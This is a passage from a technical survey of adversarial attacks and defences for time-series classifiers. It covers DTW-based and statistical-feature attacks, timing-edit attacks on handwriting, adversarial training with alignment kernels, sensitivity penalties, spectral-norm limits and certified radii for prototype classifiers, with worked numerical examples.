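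Indirect evidence also comes from Belkhouja and Doppa, who trained networks on perturbed series with their original labels. Training with l_p perturbations lowered accuracy on clean data. This could have happened because the perturbations changed the true class of some series, making their labels wrong. But large perturbations that leave the class unchanged could also lower accuracy, because training on them makes the network ignore fine details that separate the classes.

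### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW), which Sakoe described for speech recognition in 1971, lets a reading match one at a different time step. For two series X and Z of length T, an alignment is a path through a table with a row for each reading of X and a column for each reading of Z. The path runs from the top left cell to the bottom right cell, and each step moves one cell down, right, or diagonally down and right. A path through cell (i, j) matches X_i with Z_j, and the distance between them is d(X_i, Z_j), such as the absolute difference. With several channels, d compares the readings from all channels at the two time steps.

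The DTW distance is the total cost of the cheapest path. A computer doesn't need to try all the paths, because the cheapest way to reach a cell must come through one of three neighbours:

C(i, j) = min{C(i−1, j−1), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j)} + d(X_i, Z_j)

The distance is the value in the last cell, C(T, T). Take X = (0, 5, 0, 0) and Z = (0, 0, 4, 0), in which the spike is one step later and one unit lower. With absolute differences as costs, the recurrence gives this table, with the cheapest path in bold:

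| | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂ = 0 | Z₃ = 4 | Z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | **0** | **0** | 4 | 4 |
| X₂ = 5 | 5 | 5 | **1** | 6 |
| X₃ = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **1** |
| X₄ = 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 | **1** |

The cell for X₂ and Z₃, for instance, has a difference of |5 − 4| = 1. Its neighbours above, to the left and on the diagonal hold 4, 5 and 0, so adding the smallest gives it a value of 1 + 0 = 1. The DTW distance is 1, which is the difference in height, and the delay adds nothing. Comparing the readings step by step gives 0 + 5 + 4 + 0 = 9.

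DTW never exceeds the pointwise distance computed with the same d. The diagonal path pairs each reading with the one at the same time step, so its total is the pointwise distance, and DTW is the smallest total over all paths. If d is the absolute difference, the pointwise distance is the l1 distance, and if d is the squared difference, it is the square of the l2 distance. The bound can fail when DTW and the pointwise distance use different choices of d. For example, if Z is 0.1 higher than a constant X at all 200 steps, DTW with absolute differences is 200 × 0.1 = 20, while the l2 distance is 0.1 × √200, or about 1.4.

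A DTW ball contains the pointwise ball of the same size. Belkhouja and colleagues prove this for squared l2 distance, show that the DTW ball is strictly larger, and take the result as a sign that DTW suits time series. The theorem supports only half of the case against l_p norms. The larger ball includes harmless shifts that the pointwise ball leaves out, but it also includes every series from another class that the pointwise ball contains. Excluding those series requires a smaller budget, which helps only if the classes lie farther apart under DTW relative to the changes an attacker needs. The evidence that they do is a two-dimensional map of one data set, Synthetic Control, on which series of the same class form tighter clusters under DTW than under l2.

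### Summing over all alignments

DTW uses only the cheapest alignment. When the readings change, another path can become the cheapest, and at that point the distance has a kink where it has no gradient. The global alignment kernel, which Cuturi and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids the kink by adding up the contributions of all alignments:

K(X, Z) = Σ over all paths P of exp(−cost of P)

A scale factor usually divides the cost, and here it is 1. Cheap paths contribute most, and a higher K means that the series are more similar. The computation fills the same table as DTW, but each cell multiplies exp(−d) by the sum of its three neighbours instead of adding d to their minimum. For series of length 4 there are 63 paths. The next table compares X = (0, 5, 0, 0) with four versions of itself:

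| Version of X | Sum of absolute differences | DTW | Alignment kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, (0, 5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.10 |
| One step later, (0, 0, 5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 1.04 |
| One step later and 1 lower, (0, 0, 4, 0) | 9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Erased, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0.26 |

Erasing the spike is the smallest of the three changes under the pointwise sum but the largest under DTW and the kernel. Unlike DTW, the kernel also distinguishes the delayed spike from the original, because the unchanged series has three alignments of cost zero and the delayed version has only one. The unchanged series has three because the two zeros at the end can match each other in three ways. A drawback of the kernel is that many poor alignments can add up. The erased version scores 0.26 mainly because 38 alignments of cost 5 contribute 0.0067 each.

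The kernel is smooth wherever d is, so gradient methods can use it directly. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa have based a training method on it.

### Limits on statistical features

TSA-STAT, the attack that Belkhouja and Doppa propose, drops distances between readings altogether. It describes each channel by a few summary statistics S₁, …, S_m and treats an altered series X′ as similar to X if every statistic stays within its own limit ε_i:

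|S_i(X′) − S_i(X)| ≤ ε_i in every channel, for i = 1, …, m

The researchers started with nine candidate statistics and kept those that an optimiser could hold close to their original values on part of WISDM. The final set contains the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness, which measures how lopsided the readings are, or kurtosis, which measures how prone they are to extreme values. The root mean square adds little, because its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

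These features pass the spike test. Moving the spike changes none of them, while erasing it lowers the standard deviation from 0.35 to 0. But they don't depend on the order of the readings. Randomly shuffling a recording of walking leaves them all unchanged, although nobody would recognise the result as walking. Autocorrelation, the only one of the nine candidates that depends on order, wasn't included in the final set. Staying within the limits therefore doesn't guarantee that the true label survives. Belkhouja and Doppa claim that it usually does, and support this with two-dimensional maps of HAPT and WISDM, on which TSA-STAT's altered series lie at least as close to their originals as PGD's in most cases.

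The attack produces the altered series with a polynomial:

X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X² + … + a_dX^d

The powers apply to each reading separately, and each reading has its own coefficients. The experiments use degrees d = 1 and d = 2. For example, with degree 1, a reading of 2 with coefficients a₀ = 0.1 and a₁ = 0.9 becomes 1.9.

Gradient descent then searches for coefficients that minimise a loss with two parts, each with weight 1. The classification part is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the attacker's target class, with a floor of −20. Once the target class leads by 20, this part stops falling, and the search can lower the loss only by reducing the other part, the sum of the changes in the statistics. Without the floor, the search could keep lowering the loss by raising the target's lead while the statistics drifted. The limits ε_i don't appear in the loss, so the method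 discourages changes in the statistics but doesn't forbid them.

Belkhouja and Doppa measured how often the network gave the exact class that the attacker had chosen, which is harder than causing any mistake. On the multichannel sets WISDM and HAPT the rate was at least 70% in most tests, including tests on networks trained to withstand FGSM, PGD or CW. On Chlorine Concentration the attack did about as well as FGSM. The researchers also tried altered series made for a convolutional network on two kinds of recurrent network that the attack had never queried:

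| Data set | LSTM, % fooled | GRU, % fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel | 89 | 87 |
| Synthetic Control | 80 | 71 |
| CricketX | 58 | 56 |
| WISDM | 50 | 41 |
| Chlorine Concentration | 39 | 49 |
| HAPT | 37 | 43 |
| Character Trajectories | 5.7 | 5.5 |

These rates show that l_p training leaves gaps, but not that TSA-STAT is the stronger attack at equal size, because a limit on skewness and a limit on single readings have no common scale. The paper also derives a certificate for the statistical features.

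### What Theorem 1 proves

Belkhouja and Doppa justify the polynomial with a theorem. For a given X and the same limits on the features, polynomials can produce every series that additive changes X + δ can produce. They conclude that polynomials also produce some adversarial examples that additive changes cannot.

For a single series this conclusion is false. Any altered series X′ can be written as X + δ with δ = X′ − X, so it is an additive change. Conversely, setting a₀ = δ, a₁ = 1 and all other coefficients to zero turns the polynomial into X + δ. The two sets are therefore equal, and the theorem's inclusion holds only trivially.

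The extra series in the proof arise because δ must be a constant that does not depend on X. This restriction has no effect when X is fixed, but it matters when an attacker wants one recipe for many recordings. For example, multiplying every reading by 1.1 adds (0.1, 0.2) to the series (1, 2) and (0.2, −0.1) to the series (2, −1). No single δ does both, but a polynomial with fixed coefficients can, because the change it makes depends on the recording.

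The paper's experiment fits this reading. It compares polynomials of different degrees on WISDM in the universal setting, where the attacker learns one set of coefficients and applies it to new recordings. Degree 0, which the paper equates with a constant additive change, already fools the networks. Degrees 1 and 2 work better, and higher degrees bring no significant improvement. For an attack on one recording, the polynomial may make the search easier or harder, but it doesn't make any new perturbations available to the attacker.

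### Attacks that follow a chosen alignment

An attacker with a DTW budget could put DTW into the loss and use gradient descent. Belkhouja and colleagues object that each step requires a table of T² cells for every comparison, and that the search uses only the best alignment, so it finds one adversarial example and misses the others.

Their attack, DTW-AR, picks a random alignment path P at the start and keeps it. The cost of P, like that of the diagonal, is an upper bound on DTW, so an altered series that is within budget along P is also within budget under DTW. Computing the cost of one path takes time proportional to T, compared with T² for DTW. The path determines how the series warps. In the four-reading example, the bold path matches Z₁ and Z₂ with X₁, Z₃ with X₂, and Z₄ with X₃ and X₄. Minimising the cost along it produces (0, 0, 5, 0), which is the original spike moved one step later.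 A classification term like TSA-STAT's pushes the result towards the target class.

The loss also has a term that rewards distance along the diagonal, which pushes the altered series outside the l2 ball. Networks trained on ordinary attacks have seen no examples there. In tests on five multichannel data sets, DTW-AR made the attacked network output the chosen class for every input and every target. It also fooled most of the networks trained on FGSM, PGD or CW examples, and the extra term made it succeed more often. Different random paths produced different altered series from the same original. Between 96% and 98% of these series were more than 0.1 in DTW distance from every other series made from that original.

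A success rate of 100% doesn't show how far the altered series are from their originals, because the algorithm penalises distance without enforcing a maximum. Belkhouja and colleagues also found that alignment paths near the corners of the table, which match a few readings of one series with very many of the other, produce series that look nothing like the original. Their attack excludes these paths, since a small distance along some path isn't enough to make two series similar.

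### Editing time steps

A newer attack changes the timing directly. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, work with recordings of a pen's position while someone writes a character. In each round, their attack AITE makes two edits:

1. It inserts a new point halfway between two neighbouring points, in the place that contributes least to the network's score for the correct class.
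2. It deletes the point that contributes most to that score, but never an endpoint or the point it has just inserted.

The length stays the same, and the rounds continue until the label changes or the attack reaches a set maximum. Suppose one coordinate of the pen reads (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10). Inserting a 1 after the 0 and deleting the 8 gives (0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10). The pen still travels the same line, but the readings between the two edits arrive late. Such delays quickly exceed an l-infinity budget. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 and the pen crosses that range in ten steps, a delay of one step changes a reading by 0.2, which is twice a budget of 0.1.

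The altered characters were created using one convolutional network and tested, unchanged, on three others. The table shows the percentage of characters that each network still recognised. The smoothed attack is a variant of PGD that averages the gradient over neighbouring time steps so that its perturbations transfer better between networks.

| Characters and attack | Network used to create the attack | Other convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
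|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Digits, PGD | 12.4 | 74.2 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| Digits, smoothed attack | 67.5 | 71.2 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Digits, AITE | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Chinese characters, no attack | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Chinese characters, PGD | 53.8 | 75.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| Chinese characters, smoothed attack | 85.3 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
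| Chinese characters, AITE | 29.2 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

On the digits, PGD is stronger than AITE in the white-box setting, but most of its effect disappears on a network of another type, while AITE's effect transfers much better. The additive attacks had to stay within 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for Chinese characters, but AITE had no such limit, so the table compares two kinds of change rather than two attacks under the same limit.

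Handwriting allows an unusually direct check of the true label, because one can draw the altered recording and look at it. Tamura and colleagues drew the original and altered versions as images and compared them using a standard structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. AITE scored 0.746 on digits, and the six attacks with an l-infinity budget all scored below 0.6 because they make the strokes jitter. CW's much smaller changes scored slightly higher than AITE's but hardly affected the other networks. No human readers judged the results. For some characters, the classifier's label changed after a single round, which inserts one point and removes one, and these characters look almost identical to the originals.

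### Restricting the perturbation within a norm

Other recent work keeps a norm budget and adds conditions. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confines the attack to a few connected stretches of the recording and alters only selected frequencies there, within an l-infinity budget. The attack is mainly meant to fool both the classifier and a program that explains its decisions. *Fre-CW* (2025), an attack on forecasting models, adds a term for frequency content to the loss because careless high-frequency changes break the smoothness of a series and reveal the attack.

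At CERN, Fink and colleagues derive the conditions from the physics. The beam affects both detectors at once, while electronic noise affects each one separately. The permitted change at each step is therefore the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with its own limit. If both channels have the same scale and the limits are 0.3 for the shared part and 0.1 for the individual part, each reading can change by up to 0.4, but the changes in the two channels can differ by at most 0.2. An ordinary l-infinity ball of radius 0.4 would allow a difference of 0.8.

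When windows overlap, the attacker must also make the same change to a reading in every window that contains it. Without this condition, an attack that optimises each window separately could rely on giving one reading different values in different windows. Fink and colleagues impose the condition on sequences of windows, and *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) imposes it for forecasting.

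All these conditions remove series from a norm ball, so a certificate for the whole ball still covers the rest. Timing edits and DTW attacks leave the ball, so an l_p certificate doesn't cover them unless its radius is large enough to include the shift. Many papers still use the norm ball without these conditions. Baronov and colleagues, for example, write that attacks on time series must preserve smoothness and physical plausibility, but their single-step generator moves every reading up or down by the full budget.

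### When a shift changes the meaning

The spike test assumed that a delay is harmless, but for some tasks the correct label depends on timing. For example, a heart recording with 100 readings per second might have beats at steps 80, 160, 240 and 320, one every 0.8 seconds. Moving the second beat to step 130 and the fourth to step 300 changes the intervals to 0.5, 1.1 and 0.6 seconds, which makes the regular rhythm irregular.

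If the beats are identical spikes on a flat baseline, the DTW distance between the two recordings is zero, because an alignment can stretch and squeeze the baseline without adding to the distance. Any classifier with a certified DTW radius above zero for the regular recording must then give the irregular one the same label, so one of the two labels is wrong. In a real ECG the beats have width and the baseline varies, so the distance would be small but not zero. TSA-STAT's features also fail to distinguish the recordings, since moving the beats changes none of them. The l_p norms do better, because with spikes of height 5 the sum of absolute differences is 20, so a small budget excludes the change.

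Whether a change counts as small depends on what the classifier is meant to detect, and Belkhouja and colleagues accept this when they write that adversarial examples depend on the target concept. They say that DTW rightly places a Doppler-shifted signal close to the original, but a radar that measures speed uses that shift. The speed of a pen doesn't matter for reading a character but may matter a great deal for detecting a forged signature. At CERN, a peak that arrives later belongs to a different crystal angle, so a small shift inside a window leaves the label "channeling" correct but moves the angle that the operators are looking for.

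One remedy is constrained DTW, which allows X_i to match Z_j only if i and j differ by at most w steps. With w = 3, a heartbeat can move by at most 0.03 seconds without adding to the distance, and the interval between two beats can change by at most 0.06 seconds. In the example, the second beat moved by 30 steps and the fourth by 20, so neither can match its counterpart. The constrained distance is therefore 20, the same as the pointwise distance. The right value of w depends on the diagnosis, and a cardiologist is better able to choose it than the designer of an attack.

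## Training a larger margin into a classifier

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unmodified training recordings, regardless of how close each one lies to a class boundary. Robust training changes the objective to account for this distance. Some methods train the network on attacked recordings, and others penalise or limit how fast its scores change with the input. The trained classifier has a certified radius only if the limit on this rate of change holds for every input, not just at the training recordings.

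### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training series with the largest loss an attacker can cause within a budget ε:

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ max over aᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + aᵢ, w), yᵢ), subject to d(xᵢ, xᵢ + aᵢ) ≤ ε

Here w is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss, aᵢ is the perturbation of series i, and d is the distance that defines a small change. The attack is the inner maximization, and training adjusts w to minimize the resulting loss.

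For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the worst perturbation within an l-infinity budget ε lowers the logit margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The table compares the four-reading classifier from the earlier sections with one that ignores two of the readings, both applied to the series (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1).

| Weights | Logit margin | Sum of absolute weights | Worst margin at ε = 0.1 | Robustness margin |
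|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.45 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| (1.0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

On this series, ordinary training favors the first set of weights because its logit margin is larger, while adversarial training favors the second, whose robustness margin is three times as large.

A deep network has no such formula for the inner maximum, so training approximates it with an attack, usually PGD. For each batch, the program attacks the current network and then updates the weights using the altered series with their original labels. Adversarial training gives no certificate of robustness, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation and the training loss then understates the worst-case loss.

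Ma and Liang (2021) show in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* that much depends on the training budget. They gave the original and the attacked version of each ECG equal weight in the loss. One of their data sets, CPSC2018, has 5,905 training recordings, which they padded to 33,792 time steps on eight leads and scaled between −1 and 1. Training failed to converge when the attack was present from the start, so they introduced it at the 11th epoch (pass through the data) and raised its budget gradually.

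A final budget of 0.005 had almost no effect on robustness. With 0.01, the network resisted attacks up to about that size but quickly lost accuracy against larger ones. Budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 clearly reduced accuracy on clean recordings. Training took 12 hours with a 20-step attack, compared with 2 hours for ordinary training. Ma and Liang estimated that training with the 100-step attack they used for testing would take 60 hours.

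### RO-TS: adversarial training with an alignment kernel

The distance d in the objective is usually a norm, which treats a small delay as a large change. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, replace it with a distance based on the global alignment kernel, which adds up contributions from all alignments of two series. Their method is called RO-TS. It also replaces the fixed budget with a penalty, so the attacker maximises

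ℓ(f(xᵢ + aᵢ, w), yᵢ) − λ·D(xᵢ, xᵢ + aᵢ), where D = −ν·log K

K is the kernel, ν is the scale that divides the cost of each alignment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Belkhouja and colleagues say this problem is equivalent to the one with a fixed budget. With one λ for all series, however, the perturbation may be large for one series and tiny for another, because the attacker keeps altering each series for as long as the loss grows faster than the penalty.

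D is close to DTW when ν is small. K is at least the contribution of the cheapest alignment, exp(−DTW/ν), and at most that contribution times the number of alignments. Taking logarithms gives

0 ≤ DTW − D ≤ ν·log(number of alignments)

The upper limit on the gap between D and DTW grows with the length of the series. Two series of four readings have 63 alignments, so the gap is at most 4.1ν. For two series of 100 readings, the gap can reach about 172ν, so even a small ν may leave D far from DTW.

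The choice of ν can even reverse which changes count as small. The previous section compared the series (0, 5, 0, 0) with altered versions of itself at ν = 1, and the table adds the values of K at ν = 5. A higher K means a smaller penalty.

| Version | ν = 1 | ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, (0, 5, 0, 0) | 3.10 | 13.7 |
| One step later, (0, 0, 5, 0) | 1.04 | 8.9 |
| Erased, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.26 | 16.7 |

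With ν = 1 the kernel penalises a delay less than an erasure, as intended. With ν = 5 the poor alignments also contribute heavily, and the flat series matches the original so closely along many of them that K is higher than for the unchanged series. Deleting the spike would then lower the attacker's penalty. If the spike defines the class, RO-TS would train the network to keep a label that is no longer correct.

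#### The algorithm

Computing K exactly requires a table of T² cells for every series in every round. Sampling a few alignments takes less computation, but the attack uses the gradient of log K, which is the gradient of K divided by K. Sampling gives estimates of both that are right on average, but dividing one by the other gives a biased estimate of the gradient of log K. For example, if an estimate of K is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2, but the average of its reciprocal is about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

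Belkhouja and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called SCAGDA (stochastic compositional alternating gradient descent ascent), which keeps a running estimate of K for each training series. It also stores each series' perturbation between rounds instead of starting a new attack every time. One round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of series with their current perturbations, and move the weights one step down the gradient of the loss.
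2. Sample some alignments for each series in the batch and add up their contributions to K.
3. Update the running estimate to (1 − β) times its old value plus β times the new sum, where β is between 0 and 1.
4. Using the new weights and the running estimate, move each perturbation one step up the gradient of the loss minus the penalty.

With a fixed number of sampled alignments, the computation per round grows in proportion to T. The reported figure of 15% of all alignments probably refers to some smaller set. Even the shortest series in the tests, with 30 readings, has more than 10²¹ alignments, so the experiments can't have used 15% of them.

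#### What the convergence theorems cover

The first theorem shows that, on average, SCAGDA brings the worst-case training loss (the value of the objective after the attacker has maximized it) to within a gap ε of its minimum in about 1/ε² rounds. A gap ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The second theorem shows that the error of the running estimate of K shrinks along with the gap.

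Both theorems assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the objective is far from its best value. Any point with zero gradient must then be a global optimum, for the weights and for the attacker. Deep networks generally have points with zero gradient that are not optimal, so the theorems don't establish that RO-TS reaches the minimum for the networks in the experiments. The proof also assumes smooth functions with bounded slopes, but the logarithm's slope grows without bound as K approaches zero, and absolute differences have a kink where the perturbation is zero.

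Even if training converged completely, it would only minimize the worst-case loss on the training series, with perturbations penalized for their size rather than limited to a fixed budget, and would not give a certified radius for a new recording.

#### Results against ordinary adversarial training

Belkhouja and colleagues trained convolutional networks on nine data sets from the UCR and UEA archives, with 1 to 28 channels, and tested them with FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise. Networks trained with RO-TS were more accurate in most cases than those trained on FGSM or PGD examples. On most data sets, they also did better than networks trained with stability training, which adds a small penalty when Gaussian noise changes the network's output. The RO-TS objective levelled off within about 150 rounds on most data sets.

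The most informative comparison is between two versions of RO-TS that differ only in their distance. The version with the l2 norm was much less robust than the one with the kernel on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equally robust on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWordRecognition. The kernel may therefore help on some data sets, but the same λ allows perturbations of different sizes under the two distances, so part of the difference could come from a stronger or weaker training attack. The kernel was chosen because it tolerates shifts, but none of the tests used an attack that warps time, so the results show resistance only to pointwise noise.

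### Penalties on sensitivity

A network can also become less sensitive without attacks during training. The Jacobian of a network is the table of slopes ∂z_k/∂x_d, one for each score z_k and each reading x_d. A small perturbation δ changes the scores by approximately the Jacobian times δ, and the l2 norm of that change is at most the Jacobian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) times the l2 norm of δ. The Jacobian penalty therefore adds this norm to the loss:

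L = Σₙ CE(xₙ, yₙ) + λ·√(Σₙ Σ_k Σ_d (∂z_k(xₙ)/∂x_d)²)

CE is the cross-entropy, and the sums run over the N recordings in a batch, the K classes and the D readings. Ma and Liang took this method from image classification. On the long CPSC2018 recordings, the method caused numerical overflow until they averaged the cross-entropy over the batch and divided the penalty by NK.

#### The noise-to-signal ratio

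The Jacobian penalty takes no account of how large the scores are, although a slope of 5 matters less when the correct class scores 10 than when it scores 1. Ma and Liang's own method penalises the slope relative to the score. The derivation has four steps:

1. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear. Near a recording x, the score of the true class y is exactly z_y = w_y·x + b_y, where w_y is the gradient of z_y at x.
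2. If the perturbation δ is small enough to stay on the same linear piece, the score changes by w_y·δ.
3. The noise-to-signal ratio is the size of this change divided by the size of the score, |w_y·δ| / |z_y|.
4. By Hölder's inequality, |w_y·δ| is at most the l1 norm of w_y times the largest change in any reading. For an l-infinity budget ε, the ratio is therefore at most R = ε·‖w_y‖₁ / |z_y|.

The penalty is β·log(1 + R), with ε set to 1 because the signals have a maximum amplitude of 1. It applies only to recordings the network already classifies correctly. The rest of the loss trains the network to move the true class's score towards 1 and the other scores towards 0, and to keep the true class's score at least 1 above every other score.

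For the four-reading classifier with scores (m, 0), the l1 norm is 5 and the score is 0.45, so R reaches 1 at ε = 0.09, which equals the robustness margin. They match only because the rival's score is constant. The scores (1, 1 − m) give the same labels, but for this series the gradient of the true class's score is zero, so R is zero. The robustness margin is still 0.09, because an attack can raise the rival's score instead. R is therefore not a certificate even for a linear classifier. During training, R would still penalise the slope of the rival's score on series from the other class.

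#### Accuracy against noise

Ma and Liang tested the methods with 100-step PGD on CPSC2018 and on MIT-BIH, a data set of single heartbeats with 187 readings each. On MIT-BIH at a budget of 0.1, a fully connected network trained with the noise-to-signal penalty had about 75% accuracy, and a convolutional one had just over 71%. On CPSC2018 at 0.01, networks with ordinary training got almost nothing right, while networks trained with the two penalties and with adversarial training averaged more than 60% accuracy.

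The combined score in the table is the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the average accuracy over a range of noise levels. Under PGD, the noise levels go up to 0.1 for MIT-BIH and 0.01 for CPSC2018. "Random" refers to uniform noise without an attacker.

| Network and data | Noise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Jacobian penalty | Noise-to-signal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
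| Fully connected, MIT-BIH | PGD | 42.3 | 80.7 | 76.6 | 85.6 |
| Convolutional, MIT-BIH | PGD | 43.6 | 85.7 | 79.9 | 88.6 |
| Convolutional, CPSC2018 | PGD | 41.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| Fully connected, MIT-BIH | Random | 91.8 | 90.1 | 87.0 | 89.7 |
| Convolutional, MIT-BIH | Random | 93.5 | 92.7 | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| Convolutional, CPSC2018 | Random | 68.0 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 79.9 |

These scores differ from accuracy under attack. On CPSC2018, the ordinary network had about 80% clean accuracy, and its score of 41.4 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 21% over the attacked range. The network trained with the noise-to-signal penalty had about 83% clean accuracy and averaged about 76% over that range. The three defences are within about a point of each other on this data set, which is too small a difference to rank them with only 450 test recordings.

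The noise-to-signal penalty has a clearer lead on MIT-BIH. Under a second attack, which produces smooth perturbations designed for ECGs, the fully connected network at a budget of 0.1 kept over 80% accuracy with this penalty and about 50% with the Jacobian penalty. That attack was weaker than PGD, and neither attack was tailored to the defence. These ECG results from 2021 are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks could lower them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites evidence of this from image recognition, where an ensemble of four attacks called AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 out of 49 defences, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

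### Enforcing a limit through spectral norms

Penalizing the Jacobian at the training recordings does little to constrain the classifier between them. Suppose the input is a single reading, with one training example at 0 and one from the other class at 1. Suppose also that the score difference is −1 up to 0.01, rises linearly to 1 at 0.02 and stays there. Its slope is zero at both examples, so the Jacobian penalty is zero, but moving the first example to just past 0.015 changes its predicted label.

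A guarantee requires a Lipschitz bound that holds between the examples as well. One way to enforce this is to limit the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch the l2 length of a vector. The spectral norm is the Lipschitz constant of the layer Wx + b, and ReLU has a constant of 1. If the program divides each matrix by its spectral norm after every update, a plain network of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 over all inputs, including recordings outside the training set. The Lipschitz-margin bound then gives a certified l2 radius of the logit margin divided by √2, so a logit margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.35.

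The guarantee depends on calculating the norm accurately. Power iteration, the usual method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. Its estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so a proof needs a final upper bound on the norm.

Another mistake is to compute a convolution's norm by treating its filter as a matrix with one row. The filter (1, 1, 1) adds three neighbouring readings, so it stretches a long constant series by a factor of almost 3, but its norm as a one-row matrix is only √3, or about 1.73. Dividing the filter by 1.73 leaves a layer that can still stretch some series by about 1.73, and ten such layers allow a factor of about 243. The correct norm measures the filter's effect on whole series and equals its largest response to any frequency.

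Dividing by the spectral norm also shrinks directions that were not a problem. A matrix that scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 scales them by 1 and 0.17 after the division. Later layers cannot amplify the second direction, even if it separates two classes.

With the Lipschitz constant limited, training must still produce large logit margins. Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds √2·L·c to the logit of every incorrect class during training, where L is the computed Lipschitz bound. If the correct class still has the highest logit for an example, the certified radius for that example is at least c. The distance between classes also limits the radius. For example, if two series from different classes are 0.3 apart, they cannot both have a radius above 0.15.

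### Classifiers that compare with prototypes

A prototype classifier stores one or more typical examples of each class and gives a new series the label of the nearest one. Its margin needs no slopes at all. Let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the series moves by a distance t, the triangle inequality limits the growth of d⁺ and the fall of d⁻ to t each. The label therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

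(d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

With distances of 2 and 3, the certified radius is 0.5. This bound is exact if the series lies on the straight line between the two prototypes, and too small otherwise.

The formula relies on the triangle inequality, which DTW violates. For example, the DTW distance is 0 between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) and 1 between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), but 2 between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). A change of size zero under DTW can therefore double the distance to a prototype, so the formula doesn't certify nearest-neighbour DTW classifiers.

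Comparing raw recordings is often too crude, so many systems first use a neural network, called an embedding network, to map the input to a short list of features. The radius then refers to changes in the features. Khan and colleagues prove that if the embedding network has Lipschitz constant L around the input, dividing this radius by L gives a certified radius for the input. For example, a radius of 0.5 in feature space with L = 2 gives an input radius of 0.25. Making L smaller doesn't necessarily increase the certified input radius, because multiplying all features by 0.1 divides L by ten but also divides the distances between prototypes by ten.

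To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training input x to create a neighbour y, and penalise the network when the features φ move too far:

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²·‖x − y‖²)

This doesn't enforce the limit, and the researchers state that their robustness results are empirical. In their tests on images, with L set to 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs still violated the limit on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 95% did on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

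Sampling also misses the direction that the network stretches most, which is the one an attacker picks, because a random direction in MNIST's 784 dimensions is almost at right angles to it. For a linear map from 784 readings to 16 features, the largest stretch is at least √(784/16) = 7 times the average one. On MNIST, the average distance between features was 0.028 times the distance between inputs, which is close to the target. If the embedding were linear over these distances, its constant would be at least 0.2, about six times the target. For the wrist recording, with 1,200 readings and 16 features, the largest stretch would be at least 8.7 times the average.

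The penalty still improved accuracy under attack. On MNIST with an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The effect was smaller on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the CW attack needed an average l2 change of 0.194 to fool the prototype classifier both with and without the penalty. An early version of the experiment had shown much higher robustness because the researchers had mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attacker maximised, so the attack was partly optimising a term that doesn't affect the label.

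### Regularisers that do not limit the response to an attack

Two recent methods for time series describe themselves as robust in ways that are easy to confuse with adversarial robustness.

#### STELLE's scale and threshold shift

STELLE, the classifier of Ferfoglia and colleagues, describes each recording by how well it matches at least 1,000 short STL rules. It computes the match between a recording τ and a rule φ with a kernel:

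k(τ, φ) = average over random trajectories ξ of ρ_τ(ξ)·ρ(φ, ξ), where ρ_τ(ξ) = ‖ξ − τ‖² / ε

ρ(φ, ξ) is the STL robustness of the rule on ξ, and ε is a scale that the program learns. The kernel compares two patterns over the same random trajectories, namely how far each trajectory lies from the recording and how strongly it satisfies the rule. A small network then turns the matches, together with statistics on each rule's robustness in the different classes, into class scores.

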